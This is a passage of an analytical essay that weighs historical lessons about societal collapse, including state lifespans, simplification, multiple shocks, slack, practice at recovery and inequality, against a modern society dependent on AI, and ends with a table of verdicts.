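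*The diachronic trend of female and male stature in Milan* (Biehler-Gomez, del Bo and colleagues, 2023) compared 549 skeletons from one city, mostly of poor people, dating from Roman times to the present, and found no significant change in height. Men averaged 168.7 cm in the Roman period and 168.0 cm in the early Middle Ages. With only about 60 men in each period, the study could have missed a change of a centimetre or two. *Sex Differences in Frailty in Milan Over the Last 2000 Years*, a later study, found slightly worse health after the Roman period, but the difference could be due to chance.

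Childhood health probably improved in much of the west after Roman rule ended, mainly because fewer people lived in crowded towns. But the improvement came to the survivors and their descendants, and the population fell steeply over the same period, so taller skeletons two centuries later don't show that the collapse was easy to live through. Kemp himself notes that the Black Death reduced inequality, but it did so after killing up to half of Europe's people.

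### What Kemp's critics say

In a 2026 Peace Magazine review of Kemp's *Goliath's Curse*, the sociologist Stephen Harold Riggins notes that critics accuse Kemp of exaggerating the dark side of governments and the benefits of collapse. Riggins thinks Kemp also overstates the harm done by inequality and says little about the culture that gives people's lives meaning.

Somalia, Kemp's main modern example, shows why the choice of dates matters. He told Wismayer that in the decade after the government fell in 1991, maternal mortality dropped by 30 per cent, overall mortality by 24 per cent and extreme poverty by 20 per cent. Comparing the years before the fall with those around 2000 leaves out the famine of 1991–92, which killed more than 200,000 people as militias fought over food.

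Many survivors of Somalia's state collapse may eventually have gained from it. The old government had been unusually brutal, and in 1988 it bombed Hargeisa, one of the country's largest cities. Many Somalis were also herders who had never relied much on the state. The lesson that collapse can benefit survivors applies only where the state takes more than it provides and people can live without it.

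### New York in 1877 and 1977

A simple sum shows how the two conditions work together:

change in a household's position = payments it no longer makes − services it loses + services it can replace.

Suppose a farmer pays 20 sacks of grain in tax, and in return the state provides roads and protection worth 12 sacks. If the state falls and the village can replace 5 sacks' worth of these services, the farmer gains 20 − 12 + 5 = 13 sacks. If a local lord then takes 15 sacks in rent, the farmer ends up 2 sacks worse off than before the state fell.

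If a collapse ended taxation, a city clerk who pays 30 per cent of her salary in tax would keep that money. But if the collapse also stopped her water, electricity and food deliveries, she could not replace them with what she saved. Her employer might disappear too, leaving her with no salary.

Kemp's example is the New York blackout of 1977, which would have gone almost unnoticed a century before. Thomas Edison did not open the city's first central power station until 1882. By 1977, New Yorkers needed electricity for underground trains, lifts and the pumps that supplied water to tall buildings.

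The looting during New York's 1977 blackout is a less reliable part of the contrast, because larger blackouts in 1965 and 2003 brought little disorder to the city. Losing a service that people depend on causes suffering, but it does not always lead to violence or looting.

In 2000, a failure of AI systems would hardly have affected daily life. As more essential services reach the point where they cannot run without AI, a collapse becomes less likely to bring people relief.

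### Weapons that outlast the state

Kemp's second reason why modern collapse is more dangerous is that it can leave nuclear weapons behind. The bronze swords left by a Mycenaean palace could not destroy a distant city. When the Soviet Union fell, he writes in Aeon, it left 39,000 nuclear weapons and 1.5 million kg of plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Other estimates of the number of warheads are somewhat lower. Leaked diplomatic cables suggested that someone had offered nuclear materials and scientists to Egypt, and Russian scientists may have helped North Korea's weapons programme.

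The Soviet collapse could have gone much worse. Russia kept control of most of the nuclear weapons, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up theirs by 1996. The United States paid for better locks, fences and storage, and helped find civilian work for weapons scientists. If every major government were in trouble at once, there might be no one to provide such help.

A fallen state could also leave behind powerful AI models. Anyone who steals a model's files can copy them easily, which is impossible with plutonium. The thief would still need computers and electricity to run the model, so a stolen model would be most dangerous in a partial collapse, where some places kept their power and data centres.

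Penguin Random House, Kemp's American publisher, summarises his view as being that a collapse today would probably last longer and do more harm than any before it, and he does not claim that it would be a relief.

### If AI concentrates power

The old lesson might seem to apply again in one possible future, which Kemp calls "Silicon Goliath", where advanced algorithms crush democracy and freedom. A government that used AI to watch everyone and punish dissent could take far more from its people than it gave them. They might then be glad to see its systems fail.

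People could gain if the systems that controlled them failed while the systems that supplied them kept running. Suppose a government uses face recognition to enforce a curfew, and separate software runs the water supply. If only the face recognition fails, people can move freely and still have water. A government with few human police might struggle to restore control, because it would have to recruit and train people to replace the software.

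But a ruler could deliberately link the systems that control people to those that supply them. If people needed the same digital identity to buy food, receive wages and pass a checkpoint, a failure that disabled the checkpoints would also stop the food and wages. Even without such a plan, the two kinds of system might share a data centre or a model.

The harm could also fall on different people than in the past. Kings and officials often lost most when a premodern state fell, because they lived on taxes. The rulers of an AI-dependent state could keep generators, food stores and private copies of models, and city residents would run out of supplies first. The lesson that people may benefit from the loss of a means of oppression therefore holds only if they can keep what they need to live.

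### How long states last

Another popular lesson is that civilisations grow old and die, and that ours may be near the end of its natural life. The best evidence for ageing is *The vulnerability of aging states*, a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University and colleagues. The study covered 324 premodern states over five thousand years, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023).

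Scheffer and colleagues applied survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how the risk of death changes with age, to states. The yearly risk that a state would end rose for about its first 200 years and then levelled off. Some states lasted for millennia. The risk of death in humans rises much more steeply with age. It doubles every six or seven years, so a 90-year-old is several hundred times as likely to die within a year as a 30-year-old.

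Kemp, one of Scheffer's co-authors, also compiled Moros (short for "Mortality of States"), a database of about 300 states over the same five thousand years. The Kirkus review of *Goliath's Curse* quotes his average lifespans of 326 years for a state and 155 for the largest ones. Moros and the 2023 study agree on how risk changes with age, but they are not independent evidence.

Gaps in the records could exaggerate the rise in risk over a state's first two centuries. A kingdom that lasted only twenty years may have left no trace. If many such kingdoms are missing, young states will look safer than they were.

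The levelling off is also hard to interpret, because the weakest states fall first. Suppose half of all states have a 1 per cent yearly risk of ending and half have a 0.1 per cent risk, and neither risk ever changes. The average risk starts at 0.55 per cent. After 200 years most of the fragile states have gone, and the average among the survivors is 0.23 per cent. If each state's risk instead rose with age, this sorting could hide the rise.

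### Why an average is not a deadline

States can have an average lifespan of 326 years without most of them lasting about that long. If the risk of ending were constant at 1 in 326 per year, the chance of lasting t years would be e^(−t/326). About 26 per cent of states would end within a century, and 5 per cent would last more than a thousand years. A state that had survived 326 years could expect to last another 326 on average, so it would not be overdue. Scheffer and colleagues found that risk levels off after 200 years, which leads to a similar conclusion for older states.

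Many of these endings were also not collapses. The causes listed in the study include conquest and coups as well as droughts and earthquakes. In AD 960 a Chinese general overthrew the Later Zhou dynasty, which had lasted nine years, with little bloodshed. He founded the Song dynasty, under which trade and industry flourished. A list of dynasties would show one ending that year, but most people kept their homes, jobs and food supply.

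*Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates states in Europe, Asia and North Africa. In the simulation, growing neighbours annex about 70 per cent of states. The other 30 per cent fall to an internal crisis, which begins when too many ambitious people compete for too few elite positions. These shares come from the model's assumptions rather than direct observation, but they show how a table of states' lifespans could mostly record takeovers.

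Modern states can also disappear without a wider collapse. Peace Magazine reports Kemp's count that 50 of the 202 states existing in 1816 have since disappeared, 35 of them violently. One was Hawaii, which kept organised government and trade after the United States annexed it in 1898.

Even a single state's lifespan depends on the dates chosen for its beginning and end. The Roman Empire lasted about 500 years if it began with Augustus and ended in 476, or nearly 1,500 if it ended with the fall of Constantinople in 1453.

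### One world and no sample

Using an average lifespan to predict how long something will last requires many similar cases that have already ended. Past states are not similar enough to a world that depends on AI, which no neighbour could annex. There is only one such world, and it has not ended, so there are no completed lifespans to average.

In 1993 the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for predicting how long a single thing will last, but the ranges it gives here are too wide to be of any use for planning. If we observe something at a random moment in its life, there is a 95 per cent chance that its remaining life is between 1/39 and 39 times its present age. If we date the world economy from its first global financial panic, 153 years ago, the rule gives it between 4 and about 6,000 more years. If AI dependence began with the release of ChatGPT four years ago, it has between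 five weeks and 156 years left.

According to Peace Magazine, Kemp estimates a 20 to 50 per cent chance of global collapse before 2100. His averages for past states might seem to support this. If the world had the same constant yearly risk as a state with an average lifespan of 326 years, the chance over the next 74 years would be

1 − e^(−74/326) ≈ 20 per cent.

With the 155-year average for the largest states, it would be about 38 per cent. Both results fall within Kemp's range, but they simply follow from assuming that the world fails as often as an old kingdom did, through conquest or otherwise. His estimate has to rest on modern dangers such as nuclear war, climate change and AI, which he discusses separately.

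Scheffer makes a more modest claim in a University of Exeter announcement, saying that modern societies are not immune to the mechanisms that destabilised older ones, such as perceived unfairness and scarcity. That may well be true, and researchers can test each mechanism without assuming that societies have a fixed lifespan. Lifespan statistics are more useful for things that exist in large numbers, such as electrical transformers and AI chips, which fail often enough for engineers to estimate their risk.

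### Simplifying a farming society

Tainter's idea of diminishing returns also suggests that a society struggling with too many costly layers could remove some of them before it collapses. His best example is Byzantium, which survived for another eight centuries after losing its rich provinces of Egypt and Syria in the seventh century, first to the Persians and then to Arab armies. It could no longer afford its old army and administration, so it cut soldiers' pay and, according to a traditional but disputed account, gave them land to live on instead.

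Most people in a premodern society could live with its collapse because they farmed, and the layers of society that disappeared had mostly taken food from their villages, not supplied it.

The capital fared much worse. Constantinople had relied on Egyptian grain, and the state stopped distributing free bread in 618. The city's population fell from perhaps 400,000 or more in the mid-sixth century to well under 100,000 in the eighth. Plague killed many of these people, but the city could not have stayed so large without its grain fleet. Simplification saved the empire, but it did not keep most of the capital's inhabitants supplied with food.

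Far more people now live in towns than on farms, as the comparison of subsistence showed. Much of the complexity of modern society, such as water treatment, refrigeration, food distribution and hospitals, keeps townspeople alive. Losing it would endanger their lives, as a failed harvest would, more than it would relieve them of a burden such as taxes.

### Which layer to remove

Diminishing returns apply to the last layer a society added, so they do not show that the earlier layers are also poor value. A hypothetical water company illustrates this.

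| Part of the service | Yearly cost (millions) | Yearly benefit (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Pumps, pipes and treatment | 40 | 400 |
| Water testing | 10 | 60 |
| AI leak detection | 10 | 12 |
| Duplicate paperwork | 10 | 4 |

Dropping the duplicate paperwork saves 10 million and loses only 4 million in benefits, while dropping everything saves 70 million but loses 476 million in benefits and leaves the city without water. Similarly, a company that cut every department by a quarter might do serious harm even though some of its spending was wasteful.

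Leak detection barely pays for itself. If the company also worried about its AI supplier failing, it might reasonably go back to sending out inspectors, even if that cost slightly more.

A breakdown would remove whatever failed first, useful or not. That could be the pumps' control system, while the paperwork continued. The remedy therefore needs people who can tell the useful parts from the wasteful ones, and parts that they can remove separately.

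Texas came close to losing its whole power grid in February 2021, when a winter storm froze power stations and gas wells. The grid operator cut off millions of homes and businesses to match demand to the falling supply. At the worst point, the grid was less than five minutes from a complete failure that could have taken weeks to repair. The cuts prevented that failure, but the plan for making them did not protect all the electric equipment that supplied gas to power stations. Some of this equipment lost power, which reduced the electricity supply further. The state linked 246 deaths to the storm, many of them from cold in unheated homes.

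The most extreme attempt to simplify a modern city was in Cambodia. In April 1975 the Khmer Rouge, a communist movement, emptied the capital, Phnom Penh, and sent some two million people to work in the countryside. It also abolished money and markets. Between 1.5 and 2 million Cambodians died in less than four years, from execution, hunger, overwork and disease. Their experience shows that moving city people to farmland does not by itself feed them. But the regime's violence caused so many of the deaths that we cannot tell from Cambodia what a well-meant return to the land would do.

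### Planned, partial simplification

Simplification can still work when people plan it and limit it to functions they know how to perform another way. In 2006 most Dutch voters used electronic voting machines. Campaigners then showed they could tamper with one, and the government withdrew the machines. Voters went back to paper ballots and pencils, and the country still holds reliable elections. Elections are an easy case because they are rare and a count can safely take longer.

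Electricity is harder because operators must balance supply and demand every second. In 2019 the US Congress ordered a pilot programme to study whether simple analogue or hand-operated devices could replace some digital controls on the power grid. Its sponsors had in mind the Ukrainian engineers who restored power by hand in 2015. The programme aimed to protect the most critical parts of the modern grid from attack without returning the whole country to an older one.

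The same approach could reduce AI dependence. A bank might replace an AI fraud check with fixed rules for small payments, where mistakes cost little, and keep the AI for large ones. A hospital could go back to a printed rota for night staff and still use AI to read scans. Staff can set up and test the simpler method before they switch off the AI it replaces, so the substitution time has passed by the time the change takes effect.

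Some functions may have no simpler method left because the workload has outgrown the staff, as with the bank's payment reviewers described earlier. A hospital in that position would have to hire and train more specialists before it removed the AI. This could take years and would make the hospital more complex.

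## Lessons that still hold

Some lessons from past collapses apply whether people farm or live in cities, and whether trouble spreads over decades or hours. Four of them concern how much strain a society can absorb. The evidence for them is uneven, and most need rewording before they fit a society that depends on AI.

### Several shocks at once

The archaeologist Eric Cline explains the end of the Late Bronze Age kingdoms as a "perfect storm" of disasters that arrived close together. In World History Encyclopedia's interview *The Mysterious Bronze Age Collapse with Eric Cline*, he ranks them by importance: climate change, drought and famine, earthquakes, invaders, and internal rebellions. He thinks any one of these alone rarely ends a civilisation. He blames all five for the collapse, according to The Justice's report on one of his lectures, *Visiting scholar looks at the collapse of the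 Bronze Age civilizations* (2017).

*Navigating the precipice* (Galaitsi, Trump and colleagues, 2025), a paper Cline co-wrote, suggests how two shocks together could cause a collapse that one alone could not. A kingdom with a poor harvest could buy grain abroad, and this trade had let populations grow larger than local land could feed. In a drought, people could live on imports, and if trade stopped, they still had much of their own harvest, but a kingdom that suffered both shocks could rely on neither. The Hittites may have been in this position. The pharaoh Merneptah recorded sending them grain by ship, and a letter found at Ugarit urgently asks for a ship to carry grain to Hittite territory.

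Linkov, Galaitsi and colleagues (2024), in *Are civilizations destined to collapse?*, tested the idea with a computer model of ten Bronze Age societies joined by 21 political ties and 27 trade links. A society stayed stable if it kept at least two political ties and at least a third of its trade links to other stable societies. The researchers removed one or more societies, then kept removing any others that became unstable until no more did.

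| Societies removed at the start | Further losses |
|---|---|
| One (10 cases) | None in 8 cases; one more society in 2 |
| Two (45 pairs) | None for 27 pairs; one or two more societies for 15; at least five of the remaining eight for 3 |

In the model, removing either the Hittites and Egypt or the Hittites and Ugarit brought down the whole network. Linkov and colleagues dismiss the first cascade because Egypt survived. But the second, which they accept, also brings down Egypt, along with Assyria and Babylonia, and all three survived. They also chose the stability rules partly by seeing how the model behaved. With a minimum of one political tie, the network was too robust to be interesting, and with a minimum of three, it collapsed before they had removed anything. Most of the data came from Cline's book, so the model shows that such a cascade was possible but does not independently test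 his account.

Other archaeologists doubt that the disasters were as severe as Cline describes. In *Destruction and Its Impact on Ancient Societies*, Millek argues that earthquakes and warfare played a much smaller part than most accounts claim, and that the Late Bronze Age ended more slowly and less dramatically. He reviewed 153 destructions that scholars had dated to about 1200 BC and judged 94 misdated, poorly supported or imaginary. ACOUP's *Collections* (2026) still describes a series of destructions between about 1220 and 1170 BC, but notes that many sites in the attackers' supposed path were not destroyed.

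A perfect storm is also hard to refute as an explanation, because most centuries contain a drought, an earthquake and a war. It helps to look for societies that suffered several shocks together and survived. *Navigating polycrisis* (Hoyer, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) describes how the Ottoman Empire had its worst drought in six centuries in the 1590s while fighting foreign wars and putting down revolts in Anatolia. Parts of the empire lost half their people or more between the 1580s and the 1630s, but the state survived.

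Two shocks that an AI-dependent society could survive separately can still overwhelm it together, as they could a premodern one, if both draw on the same reserve or one removes the fallback for the other. Suppose a grid operator has 4 gigawatts of spare generating capacity. If it lost its AI forecasts, it would have to set aside 2 gigawatts in case its estimates of demand were wrong. A heatwave would take 3 gigawatts for air conditioning. The operator could cope with either, but not with both, which would take 5 gigawatts.

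Such coincidences would be rare if the shocks were unrelated. With 5 days of AI outage and 10 days of dangerous heat a year, the two would overlap on about 0.14 days a year (5 × 10 / 365), or one day about every seven years. In practice the shocks are related. For example, heat strains the cooling systems of data centres. On 19 July 2022, when the temperature in London reached 40°C, both data centres of the Guy's and St Thomas' hospital trust failed. Staff went back to paper, and restoring all the systems took weeks. In a war, an enemy could cut cables and power lines while hospitals were treating the wounded. Cyberattackers can choose a hot week or a public holiday, and the engineers who would restore the AI may already be busy containing the attack.

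The damage from multiple shocks depends on which ones coincide, as well as how many there are. In the Bronze Age model, most pairs of losses did no further damage. A city could pass separate exercises for an AI outage, a heatwave and a cyberattack and still fail when two of them happened together. Testing every combination is impractical, since 100 services form 4,950 pairs, but planners could start with pairs that share staff, a power supply or a backup.

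### Too little slack

Slack is whatever a society has beyond its normal needs, such as stored food, unused land or people with time to spare. Europe had little of it by the early fourteenth century. According to Davies, farmers were ploughing ever poorer land, grain yields were falling and food shortages were becoming more common. Landowners were also demanding more from the peasants. Heavy rain then ruined the harvests of 1315 and 1316, and Europe had its worst famine in more than two centuries. The Flemish town of Ypres buried about 2,800 people between May and October 1316, perhaps a tenth of its population.

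A thin margin makes a bad harvest much worse. Medieval farmers often harvested only about four grains of wheat for each one they sowed. Suppose a family sows one sack and harvests four. It keeps one for seed and pays one in rent, which leaves two to eat. If the harvest falls by 40 per cent, to 2.4 sacks, the family still needs two for seed and rent. That leaves 0.4 sacks to eat, 80 per cent less than usual. If the family eats the seed, it cannot sow the next crop.

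Davies blames the famine more on the thin margin than on the weather, but he is comparing that weather with the aftermath of the AD 536 eruption, an extreme case. Tree rings suggest that the summers of 1314 to 1316 were among the wettest in Europe in the past seven hundred years, so the stress was far from ordinary. The famine is good evidence that people without slack suffer badly from a shock, but Europe's kingdoms survived it, so it is weak evidence that their states then collapse.

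China under the Qing dynasty (1644–1911) is a better comparison because the same state faced similar shocks with and without reserves. Hoyer and colleagues describe how state granaries provided relief during droughts and famines through the eighteenth century. Officials later neglected the granaries or stole from them, and in the nineteenth century comparable shocks came with far more unrest. The loss of the granaries was only part of the reason, since the population had also outgrown the farmland, and Britain and other foreign powers were pressuring the government.

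This lesson still applies almost unchanged, because a workforce can run out of spare capacity just as a harvest can fail to leave a surplus. Suppose a control room needs ten people to run a water network by hand, and each trained person has a 90 per cent chance of being available on a given day.

| Trained people | Chance that at least ten are available |
|---|---|
| 10 | 35% |
| 12 | 89% |
| 14 | 99% |

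Adding four people makes an unreliable fallback dependable. The calculation assumes absences are unrelated, so an epidemic or transport strike would make all these figures worse.

In a society that depends on AI, slack means enough staff who can do the work without AI, enough stock to last until they take over, and suppliers that will not fail at the same time. One kind cannot always replace another, so a hospital with plenty of medicine still needs people who can read scans without AI.

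Reserves decay when nobody uses them. Stored grain rots, so Qing granaries were supposed to sell about three tenths of their stock each spring and buy fresh grain after the harvest. The skills of backup staff also fade with disuse, so they need regular practice, such as shifts without AI.

All this costs money, and a firm that pays for spare staff may lose customers to one that doesn't. That is a good argument for a common minimum in essential services, like the minimum capital every bank must hold. It would be wasteful to require the same of a firm whose customers could easily wait a month.

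### Practice at recovering

Many people think societies learn from frequent trouble. The broadest evidence comes from *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024), which compared 16 regions on six continents over 30,000 years. The study examined periods when population fell to find what predicted how far it fell and how well it recovered.

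Riris and colleagues estimated population from radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites, because nobody took a census for most of the period they studied. More people leave behind more charcoal, bones and seeds, so the number of dated remains from a period roughly indicates population. For each region, they added up the probabilities of all the dates to make a curve, then fitted a model of steady growth to it. They simulated the model 1,000 times and counted a downturn wherever the real curve fell below the simulated range. They left out downturns of ten years or less, which were more likely to be false alarms.

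The analysis identified 154 downturns, with a median length of 98 years. The causes included drought, war, volcanic eruptions and colonial conquest, according to Bournemouth University (2024), where Riris works. The cause of 65 downturns was unclear.

For each downturn, let b be the level of the curve at the start, x the lowest level and e the level at the end. The two measures are

resistance = 1 − 2|b − x| / (b + |b − x|)

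resilience = 2|b − x| / (|b − x| + |b − e|) − 1.

If the curve falls from 100 to 60 and recovers to 90, resistance is 1 − 80/140 ≈ 0.43 and resilience is 80/50 − 1 = 0.6. A resistance of 1 means the population did not fall, and a resilience of 1 means it fully recovered by the end of the downturn.

Riris and colleagues then tested possible predictors, including land use, the type of disturbance and how quickly the population fell, while allowing for differences between regions. Of these, they kept only the frequency of downturns in the final models. Where downturns were more frequent, populations fell less and recovered better. Frequency accounted for 46 per cent of the variation in resistance and 29 per cent of the variation in resilience. Farmers and herders had downturns more often than most other groups, so farming may have made people more vulnerable while giving them more practice at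 recovering.

The study's measure of frequency weakens this result. Riris and colleagues number the downturns in each region in order, divide each number by the length of that downturn in years, multiply by 1,000 and take the logarithm. Before the logarithm, a region's fifth downturn scores 100 if it lasted 50 years but only 10 if it lasted 500, although four downturns preceded it in both cases. Shorter downturns therefore count as more frequent. They are probably also shallower, since the population has less time to fall, so part of the link may come from the formula. Counting the downturns in the previous thousand years would be a better test.

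The sample also leaves out studies that found no downturns, and a disturbance that people absorbed without losing population would not appear in the data. Riris and colleagues acknowledge that the learning is speculation. They suggest that survivors got to know their land better, strengthened ties with neighbouring groups and passed on the practices that had worked.

*Recovery and resilience of tropical forests after disturbance* similarly found that forests regrew faster where disturbances such as droughts and hurricanes had been more frequent in the past. But other studies found that recovery slows as disturbance increases, particularly when people cause the damage over a short period. Frequent disturbance may help only if it resembles what the forest has adapted to and leaves time to recover.

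Jehn concludes from the population study that modern civilisation might recover slowly, because it has had little practice. Short AI outages probably don't provide much, since they are very different from a population decline that lasts a century. In September 2026, engineers repaired ChatGPT, Claude and Grok within a few hours while most users waited. The engineers probably learned something about their systems, but the public learned mainly that the service comes back. That could make people less prepared for an outage in which it does not come back.

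An outage that ends before reserves run out never tests the manual fallback. A pharmacy chain with ten days of medicine in stock has no reason to try ordering by telephone during a four-hour AI outage. An organization can learn from one only if the people who would have to do the work by hand do it during the outage.

Tsunamis show that ordinary people can learn from both disasters and drills. On the Indonesian island of Simeulue, survivors of a deadly tsunami in 1907 taught their children to run to high ground after a strong earthquake. The tsunami of 2004 killed more than 200,000 people around the Indian Ocean, but only seven of the island's roughly 78,000 inhabitants. In the Japanese city of Kamaishi, schools practised evacuation for years before the tsunami of 2011, and nearly all of their about 3,000 pupils survived. Evacuating to high ground is much simpler than operating a hospital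 without AI, so hospital staff would need longer and more frequent practice.

The lesson for AI dependence is therefore more about practice than disturbance. If a water company ran one shift in 20 without AI, an operator who works 200 shifts a year would get ten shifts of practice a year. Supervisors could keep the AI ready in case of a dangerous mistake, which is impossible in a real outage. Drills should also be far enough apart to leave time to restock and fix whatever went wrong, because a second disruption too soon would do harm and people would learn little from it.

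### Inequality and exclusion

Structural-demographic theory, which the sociologist Jack Goldstone proposed and Peter Turchin developed, attributes political crises to three pressures that build up over decades. Living standards fall for most people. Too many ambitious people compete for powerful positions, a problem the theory calls "elite overproduction". The state runs short of money and loses public trust. Under these pressures people become less willing to cooperate, so a drought or epidemic does more damage than it would in a more united society.

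Turchin, Daniel Hoyer and colleagues built the Crisis Database (CrisisDB), an offshoot of the Seshat database, to study such crises. *All Crises are Unhappy in Their Own Way* (Hoyer, Holder and colleagues, 2025) analysed 168 crises, from prehistory to the industrial age. It recorded consequences such as warfare, epidemics and constitutional reform, found that one consequence did not predict another, and concluded that there is no typical crisis. Jehn's *What Factors Allow Societies to Survive a Crisis* summarises an earlier version of the study, in which about half the crises led to civil war but only about 5 per cent ended in some kind of collapse.

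Several cases in *Navigating polycrisis* suggest that inequality and exclusion affect how long a society lasts. The hilltop city of Monte Albán in southern Mexico lasted for more than a thousand years. In its early centuries, rich and poor lived in houses of fairly similar size, and many temples and plazas were open to everyone. After about AD 800, the houses of the elite grew larger and the city's population declined. Many people probably left to get away from the city's rulers. Drought is the usual explanation, but nearby settlements grew at the same time, some of them in even drier places. Across 26 early Mesoamerican settlements, those with more shared public infrastructure tended to flourish for longer.

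*Crises Averted* (Hoyer, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) describes four societies that showed signs of a coming crisis but avoided the worst through reform: the early Roman Republic, nineteenth-century England, Russia under Tsar Alexander II and the United States in the early twentieth century. In England, for example, Parliament gradually gave more people the vote and improved protection for workers. *Flattening the curve on societal crisis* (Hoyer, Francois and colleagues, 2026) draws three recommendations from such cases: reducing inequality, strengthening the state's finances and administration, and persuading the elite to give up some short-term gains.

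Their contrasting case is fourteenth-century Egypt, where the Mamluk rulers spent heavily on monuments during floods and plague. Hoyer and colleagues write that civil war followed and the empire collapsed soon after the sultan's assassination. One line of sultans did lose power in 1382, but the Mamluk state lasted until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517. Russia's success was temporary, since revolution ended the monarchy in 1917.

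Four successes cannot show that these societies escaped because of reform. All four had expanded their territory in the decades before, which gave their governments more resources to pay for reforms and manage unrest, according to a press release from the Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna. In Jehn's summary, reforms followed 65 per cent of the crises that included a revolution, but only 23 per cent of the others. Peaceful reform before an upheaval seems to have been much less common than reform after one.

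Researchers also disagree about the theory itself. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, written by proponents, counts detailed studies of at least twenty crises and concludes that the data support the theory well. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, reviewed 127 works in cliodynamics, the field that uses mathematical models and large datasets to study history. They found many applications of the theory but few genuine tests. Critics described in the review object that a pattern across many societies does not establish a cause.

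About 30 per cent of the works use or discuss the Seshat database, so errors in it could affect much of the field. In 2021 *Nature* retracted a Seshat study on religion and social complexity. The study had treated missing evidence of certain gods as evidence that people did not believe in them, and the result reversed when other researchers corrected this.

CrisisDB is also limited because it contains only crises. Researchers can use it to help explain why some crises were worse than others, but not to learn how often equally unequal societies stayed calm. They also measure the three pressures differently across countries, using wages in one and access to farmland in another. This is sensible where records differ, but it leaves them room to choose the measure that fits the theory.

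The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people whom officials and neighbours overlook suffer more in an emergency. In July 1995 a heatwave killed more than 700 people in Chicago, many of them old, poor and living alone. The sociologist Eric Klinenberg compared two neighbouring districts with similar numbers of poor elderly residents. The death rate was about ten times higher in North Lawndale, which had lost many of its shops and residents, than in South Lawndale, where busy streets gave old people more reason to go out and more contact with others. Chicago was a modern city and the danger lasted only days, so this pattern is not limited to farming societies or to declines that last decades.

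After an AI failure, exclusion would matter most when services had to ration their remaining capacity. Suppose a welfare office can handle 10,000 claims a day with AI but only 1,000 by hand. If people with money or contacts go first, the others may go without food and stop following the rules. A published order of priority, starting with the most urgent cases, would protect more people and be easier to accept. The office would also need to reach people who have no telephone or do not speak the main language.

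AI could add another source of inequality if rich people and large firms buy private backups. They would then have less reason to pay for a public backup, although they would still need the same water network and hospitals as everyone else. Seshat's *Exploring Polycrises* leaves open whether modern industry and information technology have changed how crises develop, and says the next phase of CrisisDB will examine this.

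### The verdicts

The table applies each lesson to an AI-dependent city. "Holds if changed" means the mechanism still works, but the lesson as usually worded would be poor advice.

| Lesson | Mechanism | Condition | Does it hold today? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several shocks do what one cannot | They use up the same reserve or remove each other's fallback | The shocks overlap and share a reserve or fallback | Yes, for particular combinations | Holds if changed |
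| Societies without slack fail under stress | Fixed needs take most of what remains after a loss | Reserves are small and slow to rebuild | Yes, for staff, stocks and suppliers | Holds |
| Frequent disturbances speed recovery | Survivors learn and pass on what worked | The people who must cope get the practice and have time to recover | Only if drills involve them; short outages teach most users little | Holds if changed |
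| Inequality weakens a society under stress | Excluded people get less help and cooperate less | Survival depends on sharing and public trust | Yes for access to help; less certain as a cause of collapse | Holds if changed |
| Specialised regions suffer most when trade fails | They lose goods they no longer make | No replacement arrives before stocks run out | Yes, but distant customers may suffer most | Holds if changed |
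| Outside societies limit a collapse | They shelter, supply, teach or take over the survivors | They still function and can reach the survivors | Only if they do not share the failure | Holds if changed |
| Drought brings down states | Poor harvests cut the taxes that pay soldiers | The state lives on local crop taxes | Rarely; drought does harm in other ways | Misleads |
| A long record of survival shows we are safe | Past survival implies a low risk | Hazards and vulnerability stay the same | No, because both have changed | Misleads |
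| People can feed themselves when the state fails | Households go on farming | They have land, seed, tools and skill | Not in most cities | Misleads |
| Decline leaves time to adapt | People replace what they lose bit by bit | The loss is slow and people notice it | Not in a sudden outage; lost skills may go unnoticed | Misleads |
| Civilisation always returns | Survivors rebuild from what remains | People, knowledge and resources survive | Likely after losing AI alone; uncertain after losing industry | Misleads |
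| Collapse relieves ordinary people | Taxes and forced labour end | The state takes more than it gives, and people can live without it | Not where people need its services to live | Misleads |
| Civilisations have a natural lifespan | Risk rises with age | There are many similar cases that have ended | No, because there is only one such world | Misleads |
| A strained society can save itself by simplifying | It drops costly layers | People can live without those layers | Only for planned, partial changes with a tested substitute | Misleads |
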